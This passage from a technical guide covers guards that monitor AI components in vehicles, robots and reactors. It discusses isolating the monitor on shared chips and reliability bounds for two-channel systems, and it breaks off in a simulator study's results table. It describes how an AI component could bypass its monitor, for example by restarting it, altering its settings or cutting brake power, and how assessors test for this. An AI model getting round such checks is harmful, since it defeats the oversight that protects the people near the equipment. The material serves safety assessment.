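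If the safety argument relies on a person to intervene, the owner has to measure whether that person is paying attention. Uber had a camera facing its operators but seldom reviewed the footage unless someone reported a possible violation. Between April 2017 and February 2018, such reviews identified 18 operators who had broken the rule against using phones. The investigators found no evidence that Uber had ever reviewed the recordings of the operator in the Tempe crash.

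## Isolating the monitor from the AI on shared equipment

A monitor that works correctly on its own may fail when it shares a computer with the AI component. The AI component may overwrite the monitor's memory, take processor time the monitor needs, or send commands to the brakes that bypass the monitor. Separate computers avoid most of these problems, but they add size, weight, power consumption and cost, so makers of vehicles and robots often want to put the monitor and the AI component on one chip.

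### What freedom from interference requires

The car standard ISO 26262 calls the necessary property "freedom from interference", which means that no failure of one element may make another fail in a way that could violate a safety requirement. *A question about ISO26262* (Haworth, 2017) points out a gap in this definition, which is that an element can make another fail while doing its own job correctly. AI components are likely to do this, because a perception network that works as intended moves large amounts of data through memory and can slow down everything else on the chip. Engineers should therefore examine how the AI component affects the monitor when the AI is working normally as well as when it fails.

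According to TASKING's *Freedom From Memory Interference* (2021), ISO 26262 distinguishes interference in memory, in timing and execution, and in the exchange of information. A guard also needs control of the actuators, which gives four requirements:

- **Separate memory.** The AI component can't write to the monitor's code, data or settings. This must cover devices as well as programs, because graphics processors and network cards can write to memory without going through the main processor.
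- **Guaranteed processor time.** The monitor finishes every check by its deadline, whether the other processor cores are idle or fully loaded.
- **Protected communication.** The monitor recognises missing, late, repeated and corrupted messages from the AI component, and never acts on them as if they were valid.
- **No bypass.** The AI component can't reach the actuators except through the monitor.

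An ordinary operating system doesn't meet these requirements. *NVIDIA Linux For Safety* (Stoppa, 2026) explains that the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, has no internal boundaries and can corrupt any driver or program. Proving the monitor's code correct doesn't solve this, because the kernel can still change the data the code works on.

### The no-bypass rule

To apply the fourth requirement, the engineer lists everything that can move each actuator and shows that every path from the AI component passes through the monitor. In the driverless car, the planner should send its steering and braking requests to the monitor, and only the monitor should have a connection to the brake and steering controllers. Many vehicle networks don't verify who sent a message, so a planner on the same network as the brakes could send commands that appear to come from the monitor.

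The reactor's optimiser may move the ordinary control valve directly, because the trip has its own valve. The rule applies to the trip valve, so no output of the optimiser may open that valve, delay its closing or reset the trip.

The AI component may be able to bypass the monitor without sending an actuator command, for example by restarting the monitor's computer, changing its configuration or cutting the power to the brake controller. An assessor can test for this by securing the equipment, setting the monitor to block every command, and replacing the AI component with a program that tries every interface it can reach. No actuator should move, and the monitor should keep running.

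### Two domains on one chip

Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, built and tested a design that puts the AI component and the monitor on one chip. The design uses a hypervisor, a small program that divides a computer into virtual machines, each with its own operating system. The neural network runs under Linux in one virtual machine, the "rich domain". The sensors, actuators, monitor and a simple backup controller belong to the other, the "safe domain".

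*A Safe, Secure, and Predictable Software Architecture for Deep Learning*, an earlier proposal by Biondi, Nesti and colleagues, requires certification only for the hypervisor and the safe domain. The equipment must stay safe even if the rich domain crashes or an attacker takes it over. The rich domain handles graphics processors and complex sensors because their drivers usually exist only for operating systems such as Linux.

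The first test system was a rotating inverted pendulum, in which a motor has to keep a rod balanced upright. Linux received three processor cores and 2 GB of memory. The safe domain received one core and 256 MB, and ran a small real-time operating system. Each control cycle lasts 4 ms:

1. The safe domain reads the sensors and sends the pendulum's position and speed to the rich domain.
2. The network calculates a motor command and puts it in a mailbox that holds only the latest message.
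3. The monitor, which runs every 2 ms, checks that the pendulum is still recoverable and that a fresh command has arrived.
4. The safe domain sends the motor either the network's command or, if a check has failed, the backup controller's.

The monitor measures recoverability with an index that is 0 when the pendulum is balanced and 1 at the edge of the estimated recoverable range. It switches control from the network to the backup controller when the index reaches 1, and back when it falls to 0.1. When a push unbalanced the pendulum, the network drove it towards instability, and the backup controller recovered it.

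Nesti and colleagues timed the steps over 10,000 samples:

| Step | Shortest time | Longest time |
|---|---|---|
| Calculate the index | 0.17 µs | 0.38 µs |
| Choose the controller | 0.11 µs | 3.1 µs |
| Read the network's command | 1.7 µs | 3.2 µs |
| Full exchange with the rich domain, including the network's calculation | 289 µs | 3,976 µs |

The monitor's own steps took a few microseconds, but the slowest exchange with the network used 99.4 percent of the 4 ms cycle. The network had only 769 parameters and didn't use a graphics processor, yet its response time varied nearly fourteenfold. A late command isn't dangerous here, because the monitor would switch to the backup controller. But later exchanges could take longer than the slowest one measured, since the test's 10,000 cycles lasted only 40 seconds. By the test formula given earlier, that sample shows with 95 percent confidence only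 that fewer than about one exchange in 3,300 is late, which could still mean a late command every 13 seconds.

The second test system was a small rover that drove along a corridor. Its monitor used laser distance measurements to lower the speed limit in two steps as an obstacle got closer, and then to stop the rover. A message took 10 µs or less to reach the other domain and return in more than 99 percent of trials, which is negligible in a 100 ms cycle. When a cardboard box landed in front of the rover, the monitor triggered a stop within one cycle.

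Nesti and colleagues also simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands. The monitor limited the speed, and the rover reached the end of the corridor. They acknowledge that this may not count as a proper cyber-attack. The simulation altered the commands but didn't test whether an attacker could break through the hypervisor or starve the safe domain of memory access. The rover's safe domain also ran a reduced version of Linux and the robot software ROS 2, which sometimes behaved unexpectedly. This software contains far too much code to verify as an assured guard. Three of the seven researchers hold shares in Accelerat, the company that sells the hypervisor, so an independent test under heavy load would be valuable.

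### Why timing is hard to guarantee

Some hypervisors fix each virtual machine's cores, memory and devices at start-up, so the monitor cannot lose its core to a later scheduling decision. In *Jiao* (2026), a study of robots with a control cycle that repeats 1,000 times a second, this isolation made the cycle's timing much more regular. But the cores still share the main memory, some of the cache (fast intermediate memory), and the connections between them.

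Carletti, Brilli and colleagues (2023), in *The Importance of Worst-Case Memory Contention Analysis for Heterogeneous SoCs*, measured how much competition for memory slows programs on the type of board used for the pendulum. When three cores wrote to memory continuously, a program on the fourth ran up to 12 times slower. When the chip's programmable logic also accessed memory, the slowdown could exceed 60 times. The usual test, in which every program only reads from memory, had shown a slowdown of 1.3 times.

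Such delays would matter in the car. Suppose the monitor's check normally takes 20 ms of the 0.4 s allowed in the takeover calculation. If the check becomes 12 times slower, the total delay rises to 0.62 s, and the takeover distance at 30 m/s grows from 95 m to 106 m. If it becomes 60 times slower, the distance grows to 154 m, and a monitor that still takes over at 95 m would act much too late. These slowdowns affect programs that use memory heavily, so a small monitor whose data fit in its core's private cache should slow down less. The data for a monitor that processes laser scans may not fit.

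Graphics processors make the problem worse because their designers optimise average speed. *GCAPS* (2024) analyses Nvidia's embedded chips, where programs take turns using the graphics processor. In the worst case, a task has to wait while every other program uses its full turn. *COOK Access Control on an embedded Volta GPU* (2024) reports that when programs ran in parallel on such a chip, individual operations in a matrix calculation took up to 5.5 times as long, and a few in a neural network took up to 1,200 times as long. Fewer than 0.5 percent were slowed more than tenfold, so the slowdowns would be easy to miss in an average. The monitor shouldn't depend on a graphics processor that the AI component also uses.

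Giving the monitor priority and its own share of the cache isn't always enough to isolate it. In *Analysis and Mitigation of Shared Resource Contention on Heterogeneous Multicore*, Bechtel and Yun (2023) gave both to a program that estimates a vehicle's position from camera images, then ran low-priority programs designed to overload the cache and memory. The position error still grew by up to 4 m. *Arm DynamIQ Shared Unit and Real-Time* (2025) found that dividing the cache was less effective on Nvidia's Orin chip, which has another cache that all cores share.

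A more direct remedy is to limit how much memory traffic the AI component may generate. In Oliveira, Costa and colleagues' *H-MBR* (2025), the hypervisor counts each virtual machine's memory accesses and pauses any machine that uses up its budget until the next period begins. Without a budget, interference made a program up to 2.3 times slower. A strict budget removed the slowdown completely but left the other virtual machine with less memory access.

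These budgets count only accesses by processor cores, so devices that access memory directly need their own limits. The unit that keeps such devices out of the monitor's memory can also cause delays, because the devices share it. Costa, Martins and Pinto (2025), in *Beyond the Bermuda Triangle of Contention*, found that this sharing made small data transfers take up to 1.79 times as long.

The last defence is a watchdog, a timer that triggers the fallback unless the monitor resets it regularly. Stoppa warns that one part of the software may keep resetting the timer while the part that does the safety work gets no processor time. The monitor should therefore reset the watchdog only after completing a check on fresh data. The timer must also be a separate hardware device, since a software timer can stall with the monitor.

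### A hypervisor or separate hardware

The choice depends largely on how much the manufacturer is willing to verify. The FAA's *Use of Multi-Core Processors* (2024), guidance from the US aviation regulator, asks applicants to identify every channel through which programs on different cores could interfere. They must also verify, with all the software running on the actual processor, that the combined demand doesn't exceed what the chip can supply. Simulation is a weak substitute because chip makers keep the internal mechanisms secret. The FAA's objectives don't apply between cores linked only by conventional aircraft data buses if they share no memory, cache or internal interconnect. EASA's *Use of multi-core processors (MCPs)* (2022) is the European counterpart to the FAA guidance.

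| | Hypervisor on one chip | Separate computers |
|---|---|---|
| Main costs | Specialist configuration and testing | A second computer, with its space, weight, wiring and power |
| What engineers must verify | The monitor, the hypervisor, the chip's settings and the timing under load | The monitor, its computer and the link to the AI component |
| After an update to the AI component | Repeat the timing tests, because the new model may use memory differently | Check that the messages on the link stay within their limits |
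| What may still be common to both | Sensors, power, clock, memory, network and tools | Sensors, power, network and tools |

The 61508 Association's *Integrated and Separate* (2017) describes the same choice for process plants. The options range from control and safety systems with separate logic units, networks and engineering workstations to both systems running in the same logic unit. According to the guide, one reason to separate them is that separate systems need less analysis, and a combined unit may need significant extra technical and organisational measures.

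Separate hardware is the better choice for the reactor because its trip function needs little computing power and a plant has room for another cabinet. A car maker can use both approaches by running the AI component and a more capable monitor under a hypervisor, and putting last-resort braking on a small separate computer.

### Shared parts that defeat isolation

Separating the software leaves some common causes of failure in place. The ISO 26262 analysis of joint failures described earlier (listed as dependent failure analysis in Semiconductor Engineering's *ISO 26262*) therefore has to cover shared parts too. The table gives one practical test for each part that an AI component and its monitor commonly share.

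| Shared part | How it can defeat isolation | Assessor's test |
|---|---|---|
| Processor and memory | Heavy AI load delays the monitor | Flood the AI's domain with load while timing the monitor |
| Sensors | One wrong reading misleads both | Freeze or falsify each sensor in turn and check that the guard still acts |
| Power | A sudden AI load lowers the voltage and restarts the monitor | Switch the AI between idle and full load at the lowest permitted voltage, then short-circuit its supply |
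| Clocks | Old data look fresh, or an energy-saving feature slows the monitor's core | Stop and shift the shared clock, and heat the chip until it slows itself down |
| Network | AI traffic blocks sensor readings or imitates them | Saturate the network from the AI's side, then send forged and repeated messages |
| Calibration data | One wrong value misleads both | Load a plausible wrong value and check that an independent measurement exposes it |
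| Update channels | An AI update changes the monitor or its settings | Try to change the monitor with the AI's update credentials, and interrupt an AI update halfway |
| Development tools | One faulty compiler or library puts the same error in both | Build the monitor with a second, unrelated compiler and compare both versions on recorded emergencies |

The assessor should run the flooding test on the final hardware and settings, trying reads, writes and copies separately and together, with the graphics processor and network also busy. Carletti and colleagues found that the most harmful pattern differs between chips. An external instrument should measure the time from a change at the sensor to the response at the actuator, because a stalled monitor may not record its own delay. If the monitor completes 3 million checks with none late, the assessor can be 95 percent confident that fewer than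 one check in a million is late. This takes 100 minutes at one check every 2 ms, but the result covers only the load patterns tested.

Errors in calibration data are easy to overlook because both systems work normally and agree. Suppose the car's planner and monitor calculate speed from the same incorrect wheel-size setting, which makes the speed read 5 percent low. At a true 30 m/s, the monitor uses 28.5 m/s and takes over 87 m from the obstacle instead of 95 m. If the planner is accelerating and the sensing error has used up the margin, the car hits the obstacle at about 10 m/s. A second speed measurement that doesn't depend on the wheels, such as radar, would reveal the error.

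In a plant, one engineering workstation may be able to change both the optimiser and the trip. The 61508 Association notes that such workstations normally have access protection to prevent accidental changes to the safety system. It also recommends separate documentation and test procedures, and preferably separate teams, because one engineer can make the same mistake in both systems. For a reactor whose optimiser receives frequent updates, a physical key switch on the trip adds a barrier that doesn't depend on the workstation's software. The assessor can test the switch by locking it and then trying to change the temperature limit from the workstation.

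## Calculating how much safety the separation provides

Two protective devices can fail together even if they share no processor, sensor or power supply, because both have to handle the same demand. If a reactor has two trips that can each stop the feed, and each has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³, engineers can multiply these to get a system pfd of 10⁻⁶ only if the trips fail independently. *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) reports that experiments with separately developed programs have repeatedly shown that engineers cannot assume independence.

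### Why the two probabilities cannot be multiplied

Some demands are harder than others. Suppose 1 percent of the demands on the reactor's trips are hard, perhaps because the temperature rises unusually fast. Each trip fails on a tenth of the hard demands and never on the others, so each has a pfd of 0.01 × 0.1 = 10⁻³. Even if the trips fail independently of each other on hard demands, both fail on 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 10⁻⁴ of all demands, which is a hundred times the product of the two pfds. When the first trip fails, the demand must be hard, so the chance that the second fails too is one in ten instead of one in a thousand.

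Littlewood and Miller gave the general formula in 1989:

pfd of the system = pfd_A × pfd_B + Cov(θ_A, θ_B)

Here θ_A is the difficulty of a demand for channel A, meaning the probability that a program developed the same way as A's would fail on it. θ_B is the same for channel B. The covariance measures how much the two difficulties vary together across demands. In the example it is 10⁻⁴ − 10⁻⁶ = 9.9 × 10⁻⁵, or 99 percent of the total.

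The covariance can also be negative. If the second trip measured pressure and had trouble only with demands that the first handled easily, the two would never fail together. This possibility is a good reason to give the trips different kinds of sensor, but it doesn't justify a numerical claim about the benefit. Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, know of no way to establish a negative association with high confidence for a particular system, and say that measuring the dependence seems as hard as measuring the pfd of the whole system, which is generally infeasible for the reasons given at the start.

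Some assessors multiply deliberately pessimistic pfds and hope that this compensates for the dependence. Littlewood and Povyakalo describe this practice in *Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* and try to give it a formal basis. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) object in *Modeling the probability of failure on demand* that nobody can tell how much pessimism is enough. In the example, an assessor who doubled both pfds would claim 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is still 25 times too low. They would have to multiply each pfd by ten to reach the true figure.

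### A channel simple enough to be perfect

Littlewood and Rushby found a legitimate way to multiply two numbers. The idea came from Sizewell B, a British nuclear power station whose protection system one of them helped assess in the early 1990s. The reactor has a primary and a secondary protection system, and either can shut it down. The primary system runs on software. It also tests its own hardware and manages its spare parts, so it needs about 100,000 lines of code. Nobody thought it plausible to claim that so much code was free of faults, and the system was required to have a probability of failure on demand (pfd) no worse than 10⁻³. The secondary system is hard-wired, does much less, and doesn't depend on software.

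With a design that simple, an engineer might reasonably claim that it contains no design faults at all. Littlewood and Rushby call such a channel "perfect", meaning that it will never fail in a way that matters for safety, however long it is in use. (They leave out broken hardware, which engineers can calculate separately.) A regulator would not accept perfection as certain but might accept it as probable. The simple channel B therefore gets a probability of imperfection, *p*_B, while the complex channel A keeps its ordinary pfd, *p*_A. The proof takes three steps:

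1. The system fails only if both channels fail. A perfect B never fails, so the system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect.
2. Assume the worst about an imperfect B, namely that it fails on every demand on which A fails. The probability of a system failure is then at most the probability that A fails and B is imperfect.
3. B either has a design fault or doesn't, whichever demand comes next. If *p*_A is known, learning that B is imperfect therefore doesn't change the chance that A fails on that demand. The two probabilities multiply, and the pfd of the system is at most *p*_A × *p*_B.

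The third step doesn't work with two ordinary pfds, because B failing on a demand suggests that the demand is hard, which makes A more likely to fail too. We learn nothing about a particular demand from knowing only that B has a fault somewhere.

If the complex channel has a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of 10⁻³ and there is a 1 percent chance that the simple channel is imperfect, the system's pfd is at most 10⁻³ × 10⁻² = 10⁻⁵. At one demand a year, that is at most one accident every 100,000 years on average.

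This figure is an average over all the systems that the same developers might have built. Popov (2021), in *Conservative reliability assessment of a 2-channel software system*, works out the distribution behind it. The simple channel has a 99 percent probability of being perfect, in which case the system never fails. In the remaining 1 percent of cases, the pessimistic assumption is that the simple channel is useless and the pfd is 10⁻³. A flawed system would then have an accident every 1,000 years, and the average does not lower that risk for the people living near it.

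### Causes common to both channels

The product leaves out whatever could defeat both channels at once, such as a misunderstood safety requirement or a shared sensor. Littlewood and Rushby cover these with a third number, *C*, the probability that such a common fault exists. They assume that the system then fails on every demand, so the bound becomes:

*C* + (1 − *C*) × *p*_A × *p*_B

They suggest 10⁻⁵ for *C*, which gives about 2 × 10⁻⁵ in the example. This choice of *C* follows British practice, where assessors commonly reject any claim below 10⁻⁴ or 10⁻⁵ for a whole system, and the recommended limit for common-cause faults in civil nuclear systems is 10⁻⁵.

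*C* soon dominates the total. Better testing and a stronger proof might bring both *p*_A and *p*_B down to 10⁻⁴, and their product to 10⁻⁸, but the bound would stay at about 10⁻⁵. Zhao and colleagues cite a claimed pfd of 10⁻⁹ for the combined safety instrumentation of the UK version of the European Pressurised Reactor. An assessor using this formula to support that figure would have to believe that the chance of any common fault is below one in a billion.

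Each of the three numbers needs different evidence. Littlewood and Rushby think testing with realistic demands can feasibly show values of *p*_A down to about 10⁻⁴. For *p*_B, they rely on a precise specification, a mechanically checked proof and tests without failures. They consider values between 10⁻² and 10⁻⁴ credible, but admit that nobody has experience assessing such probabilities. If the simple channel fails even one test, *p*_B becomes 1, and they require the developers to replace the whole channel rather than repair it. For *C*, the evidence comes from analysing the requirements and everything the channels share.

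### Doubts that are linked

An assessor never knows *p*_A and *p*_B exactly, and the doubts about them may be linked. For example, the assessor may be 90 percent sure that the developers understood how the reactor behaves. If they did, *p*_A is 10⁻⁴ and *p*_B is 10⁻³. If they didn't, both are a hundred times higher. The averages are then about 1.1 × 10⁻³ and 1.1 × 10⁻², and multiplying them gives 1.2 × 10⁻⁵. But the average of *p*_A × *p*_B is 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ + 0.1 × 10⁻³, or about 10⁻⁴. This is about eight times higher, and almost all of it comes from the case in which the developers misunderstood the reactor.

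Littlewood and Rushby hope that a generous value for *C* will allow for this link. Littlewood and Povyakalo instead derive bounds that hold however the doubts are linked. The simplest bound comes from multiplying the claims and adding the doubts. An assessor who is 95 percent confident that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90 percent confident that *p*_B is below 10⁻⁴ can be at least 85 percent confident that the system's pfd is below 10⁻⁸.

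A confidence statement doesn't show how high the pfd could be in the remaining 15 percent of cases. For a risk calculation, the owner needs the average pfd, which can be much higher than the stated limit. With 95 percent confidence that *p*_A is below 10⁻⁵ and 95 percent confidence that *p*_B is below 10⁻², the bound on the average is about 0.05, or one failure in 20 demands. Littlewood and Povyakalo's bound is this high because it allows for the possibility that both claims are wrong at once and that the system then always fails. In general, the bound is roughly the smaller of the two doubts.

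An assessor can avoid this by ruling out extreme values of *p*_A and *p*_B. If they are also certain that *p*_A is below 10⁻³ and *p*_B is below 10⁻¹, the bound falls to about 5 × 10⁻⁶. The paper gives 10⁻⁵ because one term in its worked example is too large by a factor of 100. Certainty is hard to justify, but these limits are much weaker than the original claims, and tests can support the limit on *p*_A.

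The assessor can also get a bound by adding one standard deviation to the average of each number and multiplying the results. In the example of the poorly understood reactor, this gives 1.6 × 10⁻⁴, which is above the true value of 10⁻⁴. Multiplying pessimistic figures is sound when done this way, but only because one of the numbers is a probability of imperfection.

### Channels that are almost perfect

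Tests can't distinguish a perfect channel from one that fails once in a billion demands. Zhao and colleagues therefore replace perfection with "quasi-perfection", a pfd below some very small threshold ε. If *p*_B is now the probability that the simple channel misses this threshold, the bound is:

ε × (1 − *p*_B) + *p*_A × *p*_B

The first term covers the case where channel B is quasi-perfect. The system can't fail more often than B does, so in that case its pfd is at most ε. The second term is the same as before.

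The bound depends strongly on the choice of ε. Zhao and colleagues give the example of a reactor with two demands a year for 50 years. For 99 percent confidence that the channel survives all 100 demands, ε should be about 10⁻⁴. With *p*_A = 10⁻³ and *p*_B = 10⁻², this gives a bound of 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, eleven times the bound of 10⁻⁵ under pure perfection. Lowering ε to 10⁻⁷ brings the bound almost down to 10⁻⁵, but the assessor then has to justify a much stricter threshold.

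The advantage of quasi-perfection is that successful tests can eventually raise confidence in it. The table shows upper bounds on the system's pfd, each with at least 85 percent confidence. Zhao and colleagues calculated them for a complex channel with a pfd below 10⁻⁴ and an ε of 10⁻⁶. Each column uses a different probability, judged by the assessor before any tests, that the simple channel was perfect.

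| Tests of the simple channel without failure | Initial belief in perfection 22% | Initial belief in perfection 90% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.8 × 10⁻⁵ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 1,000 | 7.7 × 10⁻⁵ | 5.7 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100,000 | 7.4 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10 million | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ | 1.0 × 10⁻⁶ |

The 22 percent comes from an experiment by Knight and Leveson, in which six of 27 separately written programs never failed. Zhao and colleagues stress that the numbers are only illustrative, but they suggest that 100,000 tests strengthen the case for the simple channel less than a better design process that justifies a higher initial belief. Tests matter more only when their number exceeds 1/ε, which is a million here. At one simulated demand a minute, 10 million tests would take 19 years.

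### What a failure in service does to the calculation

All these bounds assume that no failures have occurred. Popov examined what happens if an assessor keeps updating them with operating experience. Strangely, if the complex channel (A) fails and the simple channel (B) handles the demand, the updated probability that B is perfect becomes 1. This happens because step 2 of the proof pessimistically assumes that an imperfect B fails whenever A does, so a B that succeeds when A fails must be perfect.

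The assumption is harmless in a bound calculated before operation, but the assessor can't treat it as fact when updating the estimates from operating experience. After the complex channel fails, the assessor should raise the estimate of *p*_A and leave *p*_B unchanged, unless the failure also casts doubt on the requirements.

Popov also warns against recording only whether the system as a whole succeeded. If the simple channel fails and the complex one stops the reactor, a system-level log records a success, even though the failure disproves the claim that the simple channel is perfect and the pfd of the system may be as high as *p*_A. The operator should therefore log each channel's response to every demand.

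### An AI component and its monitor

A reactor with two trips is a special case, because both channels wait for the same demand. An AI component runs all the time, and only its monitor waits for a demand. Littlewood and Rushby extend the result to this arrangement by replacing the pfd of channel A with a rate:

rate of missed dangers ≤ *M*₁ + *F*_A × *P*_B1

*F*_A is the rate at which the AI component acts dangerously, *P*_B1 is the probability that the monitor is imperfect at detecting this, and *M*₁ covers failures of anything the two share. Littlewood and Rushby had conventional aircraft software in mind, but their proof does not depend on how the monitored component works. An engineer who knows how often the AI component acts dangerously can therefore use the result without knowing why it does so. Bloomfield and Rushby apply it to AI on this basis, provided the monitor is assured strongly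 enough to count as possibly perfect.

If a driverless car's planner causes an emergency once in 10,000 hours, and the chance that the monitor is imperfect is one in 1,000, the rate of missed emergencies falls from 10⁻⁴ an hour to 10⁻⁷ an hour plus *M*₁.

A similar formula covers false activations, the monitor's false alarms:

rate of false activations ≤ *M*₂ + *F*_B2 × *P*_B2

*P*_B2 is the probability that the monitor has a fault of this kind, *F*_B2 is how often it would then intervene falsely, and *M*₂ again covers shared parts. The AI component's own failure rate doesn't appear, so a better planner doesn't reduce false activations by a faulty monitor. If tests show that even a faulty monitor would brake falsely at most once in 1,000 hours, and *P*_B2 is also one in 1,000, the rate is 10⁻⁶ an hour. Without such tests, Littlewood and Rushby would want *P*_B2 to be around 10⁻⁶, unless false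 activations do little harm.

To compare the two risks, the designer multiplies each rate by the harm each event causes. In the example, false activations are ten times as frequent as missed emergencies. If an unnecessary stop on a quiet street does a hundredth of the harm of a missed emergency, false activations cause a tenth as much total harm as missed emergencies. On a motorway, where a stop might do half the harm of a missed emergency, they would cause five times as much.

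### A perfect monitor of the wrong thing

A perfect monitor does exactly what its designers specified, but the specification itself can be wrong. On 12 May 1997, the pilots of American Airlines Flight 903, an Airbus A300, were trying to recover from a series of stalls when the aircraft rolled at more than 40 degrees a second. A monitor treated roll rates that high as physically implausible, and therefore as a sign that a data bus had failed. It reset the bus, and the pilots' main instrument displays went blank for a while as they were still trying to recover. Littlewood and Rushby point out that the monitor worked as specified.

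The opposite error occurred on an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London on 8 February 2005. Two engines stopped because their tanks were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers move fuel between the tanks, and the one in charge could no longer send its commands. A separate device measured the fuel levels and could have warned the crew, but the warning computer used its signal only if both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby suspect that the designers added this condition to prevent false alarms. They recommend monitoring a property taken directly from the safety argument, such as the distribution of fuel between the tanks. This would have revealed the problem much earlier.

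How well a monitored property matches the real danger varies from one situation to another, so it can't be perfect in the sense of the theorem. The designer has to estimate it separately, as coverage. If a guard that works exactly as specified would handle a share *c* of the AI component's dangerous actions, the formula becomes:

rate of accidents ≤ *M*₁ + *F*_A × [(1 − *c*) + *c* × *P*_B1]

For the car's planner, 90 percent coverage leaves about 10⁻⁵ accidents an hour, a hundred times the earlier figure. A better proof of the monitor's code would barely lower that rate. The designer should instead try to catch the 10 percent of dangerous actions that the monitor misses, for example by adding a check on steering. Coverage also depends on which dangerous actions the AI component tends to produce, so retraining the component can change it.

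### Guards that use learned perception

A guard that sometimes makes mistakes is certainly imperfect, so *p*_B is 1 and the bound is simply *p*_A, as if there were no guard. This applies even to a pedestrian detector whose developers report that it finds 99.9 percent of pedestrians. Such a guard may still prevent many accidents, but the theorem doesn't account for them, so the engineer has to return to the formula with the covariance.

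The tester then has to measure joint failures directly. If the planner's network and the guard's network each miss one pedestrian in 10,000, the rate at which both miss the same one could be anything from zero to one in 10,000. Showing with 95 percent confidence that it is below one in a million takes 3 million encounters without a joint miss. Examining only the pedestrians that the first network missed takes just as many encounters, because the tester would need 300 of those, all detected by the second network. Staging difficult scenes on a test track is quicker, but the tester then has to know how common such scenes are on real roads.

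Dependence between two networks is much easier to show than independence. If the second network misses ten of the first hundred pedestrians that the first one missed, the joint miss rate is about one in 100,000, a thousand times the product of the two miss rates. Bloomfield and Rushby likewise think developers can detect signs of dependence, or gain modest confidence in independence. They doubt that anyone can go much further, because difficult cases don't seem to become rarer as developers collect more of them.

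Learned guards are more useful in front of an assured one. The engineer can treat the planner and its learned guard together as the complex channel and measure how often a dangerous action gets past both. Suppose this happens less than once in 100,000 hours. Showing that takes 300,000 hours without such an event. If an assured emergency brake with a *p*_B of 10⁻³ stands behind them, the rate falls to 10⁻⁸ an hour. This figure applies only to hazards that the brake covers and excludes failures from shared causes. Showing 10⁻⁸ by driving alone would take 300 million hours. The calculation doesn't require the two learned parts to be independent, because the engineer measured them together.

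### The assurance argument, claim by claim

Engineers present such reasoning in an assurance case. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, it consists of claims about the system, evidence (from observations, measurements or experiments), and an argument that builds from the evidence through smaller claims to one main claim. Bloomfield and Rushby want others to actively challenge the argument, so it helps to write down in advance what would defeat each claim.

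For the reactor with the AI optimiser, the main claim might be that the vessel bursts from overheating less than once in 10,000 years (10⁻⁴ a year). The table divides this risk among five smaller claims. The figures are invented, but all are within the ranges discussed above.

| Claim | Accidents a year | Evidence | What would defeat it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The trip has to act at most 0.05 times a year | (multiplies the next three rows) | Six years without a demand from the optimiser, and a separate conventional function that reduces the feed in nine cases out of ten | A new version of the optimiser, or a new product |
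| Broken parts disable the trip on at most one demand in 1,000 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ | Failure rates, test records and a log of every bypass | Missed tests or long bypasses |
| The chance of a design fault in the trip is at most 2 in 10,000 | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | A short specification, a proof of the logic, independent review and tests without failures | A single failure caused by the design |
| The trip's limit is right for all but 2 in 10,000 excursions | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | The worst-case temperature calculation and 15,000 simulated excursions | A kind of excursion that the simulation leaves out |
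| Shared causes produce at most one accident in 100,000 years | 1 × 10⁻⁵ | Analysis and tests of power, sensors, tools and maintenance | An undocumented connection |

The total is 8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, which leaves a small margin. More than half of that total comes from broken parts, so testing the valve more often would reduce the risk more than further work on the trip's logic. The third claim is the most ambitious. It is near the optimistic end of the range Littlewood and Rushby consider credible, and only a very simple trip could support it.

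The table covers only one hazardous event. The build-up of unreacted material in a cold vessel needs a separate argument, in which the interlock takes the place of the trip. The owner also has to show that the list of hazards is complete and that an unnecessary trip does no serious harm. None of the rows relies on the optimiser to make good decisions, although the first row depends on its rate of bad decisions.

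Operators can check some of the smaller claims continuously. Bloomfield and Rushby describe "safety performance indicators", measurements that show when a supporting claim is becoming doubtful, before an accident disproves the main one. A car might record how often it passes within a metre of a pedestrian. The reactor's owner could count how often the temperature comes within five degrees of the trip's limit. If that number doubles, the first row of the table needs rechecking, even if the trip has never activated.

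The doubts about the individual claims also add up. If the owner is 95 percent confident in each of the five claims, their confidence that all five hold may be as low as 75 percent. To be at least 95 percent confident that all five hold, the owner needs 99 percent confidence in each. This raises the number of simulated excursions needed from 15,000 to 23,000, and the optimiser's required record without a demand from six years to more than nine, all with the same version of the model.

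## Keeping the safety argument valid when the AI changes

Developers may retrain an AI component every few weeks, so few versions stay in service long enough to build up a record of their own. If the safety argument rests on a guard, developers should be able to retrain or replace the component without redoing the argument. Wan and colleagues consider this prospect the main attraction of guards for learned components, because new versions appear faster than anyone can recertify the whole system.

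The promise usually relies on the earlier formula, which multiplies the AI component's hazard rate by the share of hazards the guard misses. The assessor measures the guard's coverage once and then estimates only the hazard rate of each new version, which takes far less testing than measuring accidents directly. Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022), in *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, call this solution "illusory" because coverage depends on the AI component as well as the guard.

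### A safer driver in a less safe car

Terrosi and colleagues tested this in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A single neural network handled everything from perception to steering and braking, and they saved it at five stages of its training. The monitor combined conventional software with a laser scanner that the network didn't use. It tracked objects across two successive scans and triggered emergency braking when the car was too close to an object to stop comfortably before reaching it.

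A fair comparison has to expose the monitor to the same crashes that the network causes alone. If the monitor ran freely, an early false alarm could slow the car so that it never met the hazard. The researchers therefore replayed each trip:

1. The network drives without the monitor until it crashes or reaches its destination, and the simulator records every action.
2. The simulator repeats the trip exactly. The monitor runs, but it can't brake yet, and any alert at this stage counts as a false alarm.
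3. Two seconds before the recorded crash, the simulator lets the monitor brake.
4. If the car avoids the crash, the monitor has resolved the hazard.

Coverage is the share of recorded crashes that the monitor prevents. Each version of the network faced 2,400 test scenarios, which combined 150 starting points, four traffic levels and four random variations. These are the results for the lightest traffic:

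| Training stage | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.95 | 76% | 0.228 |
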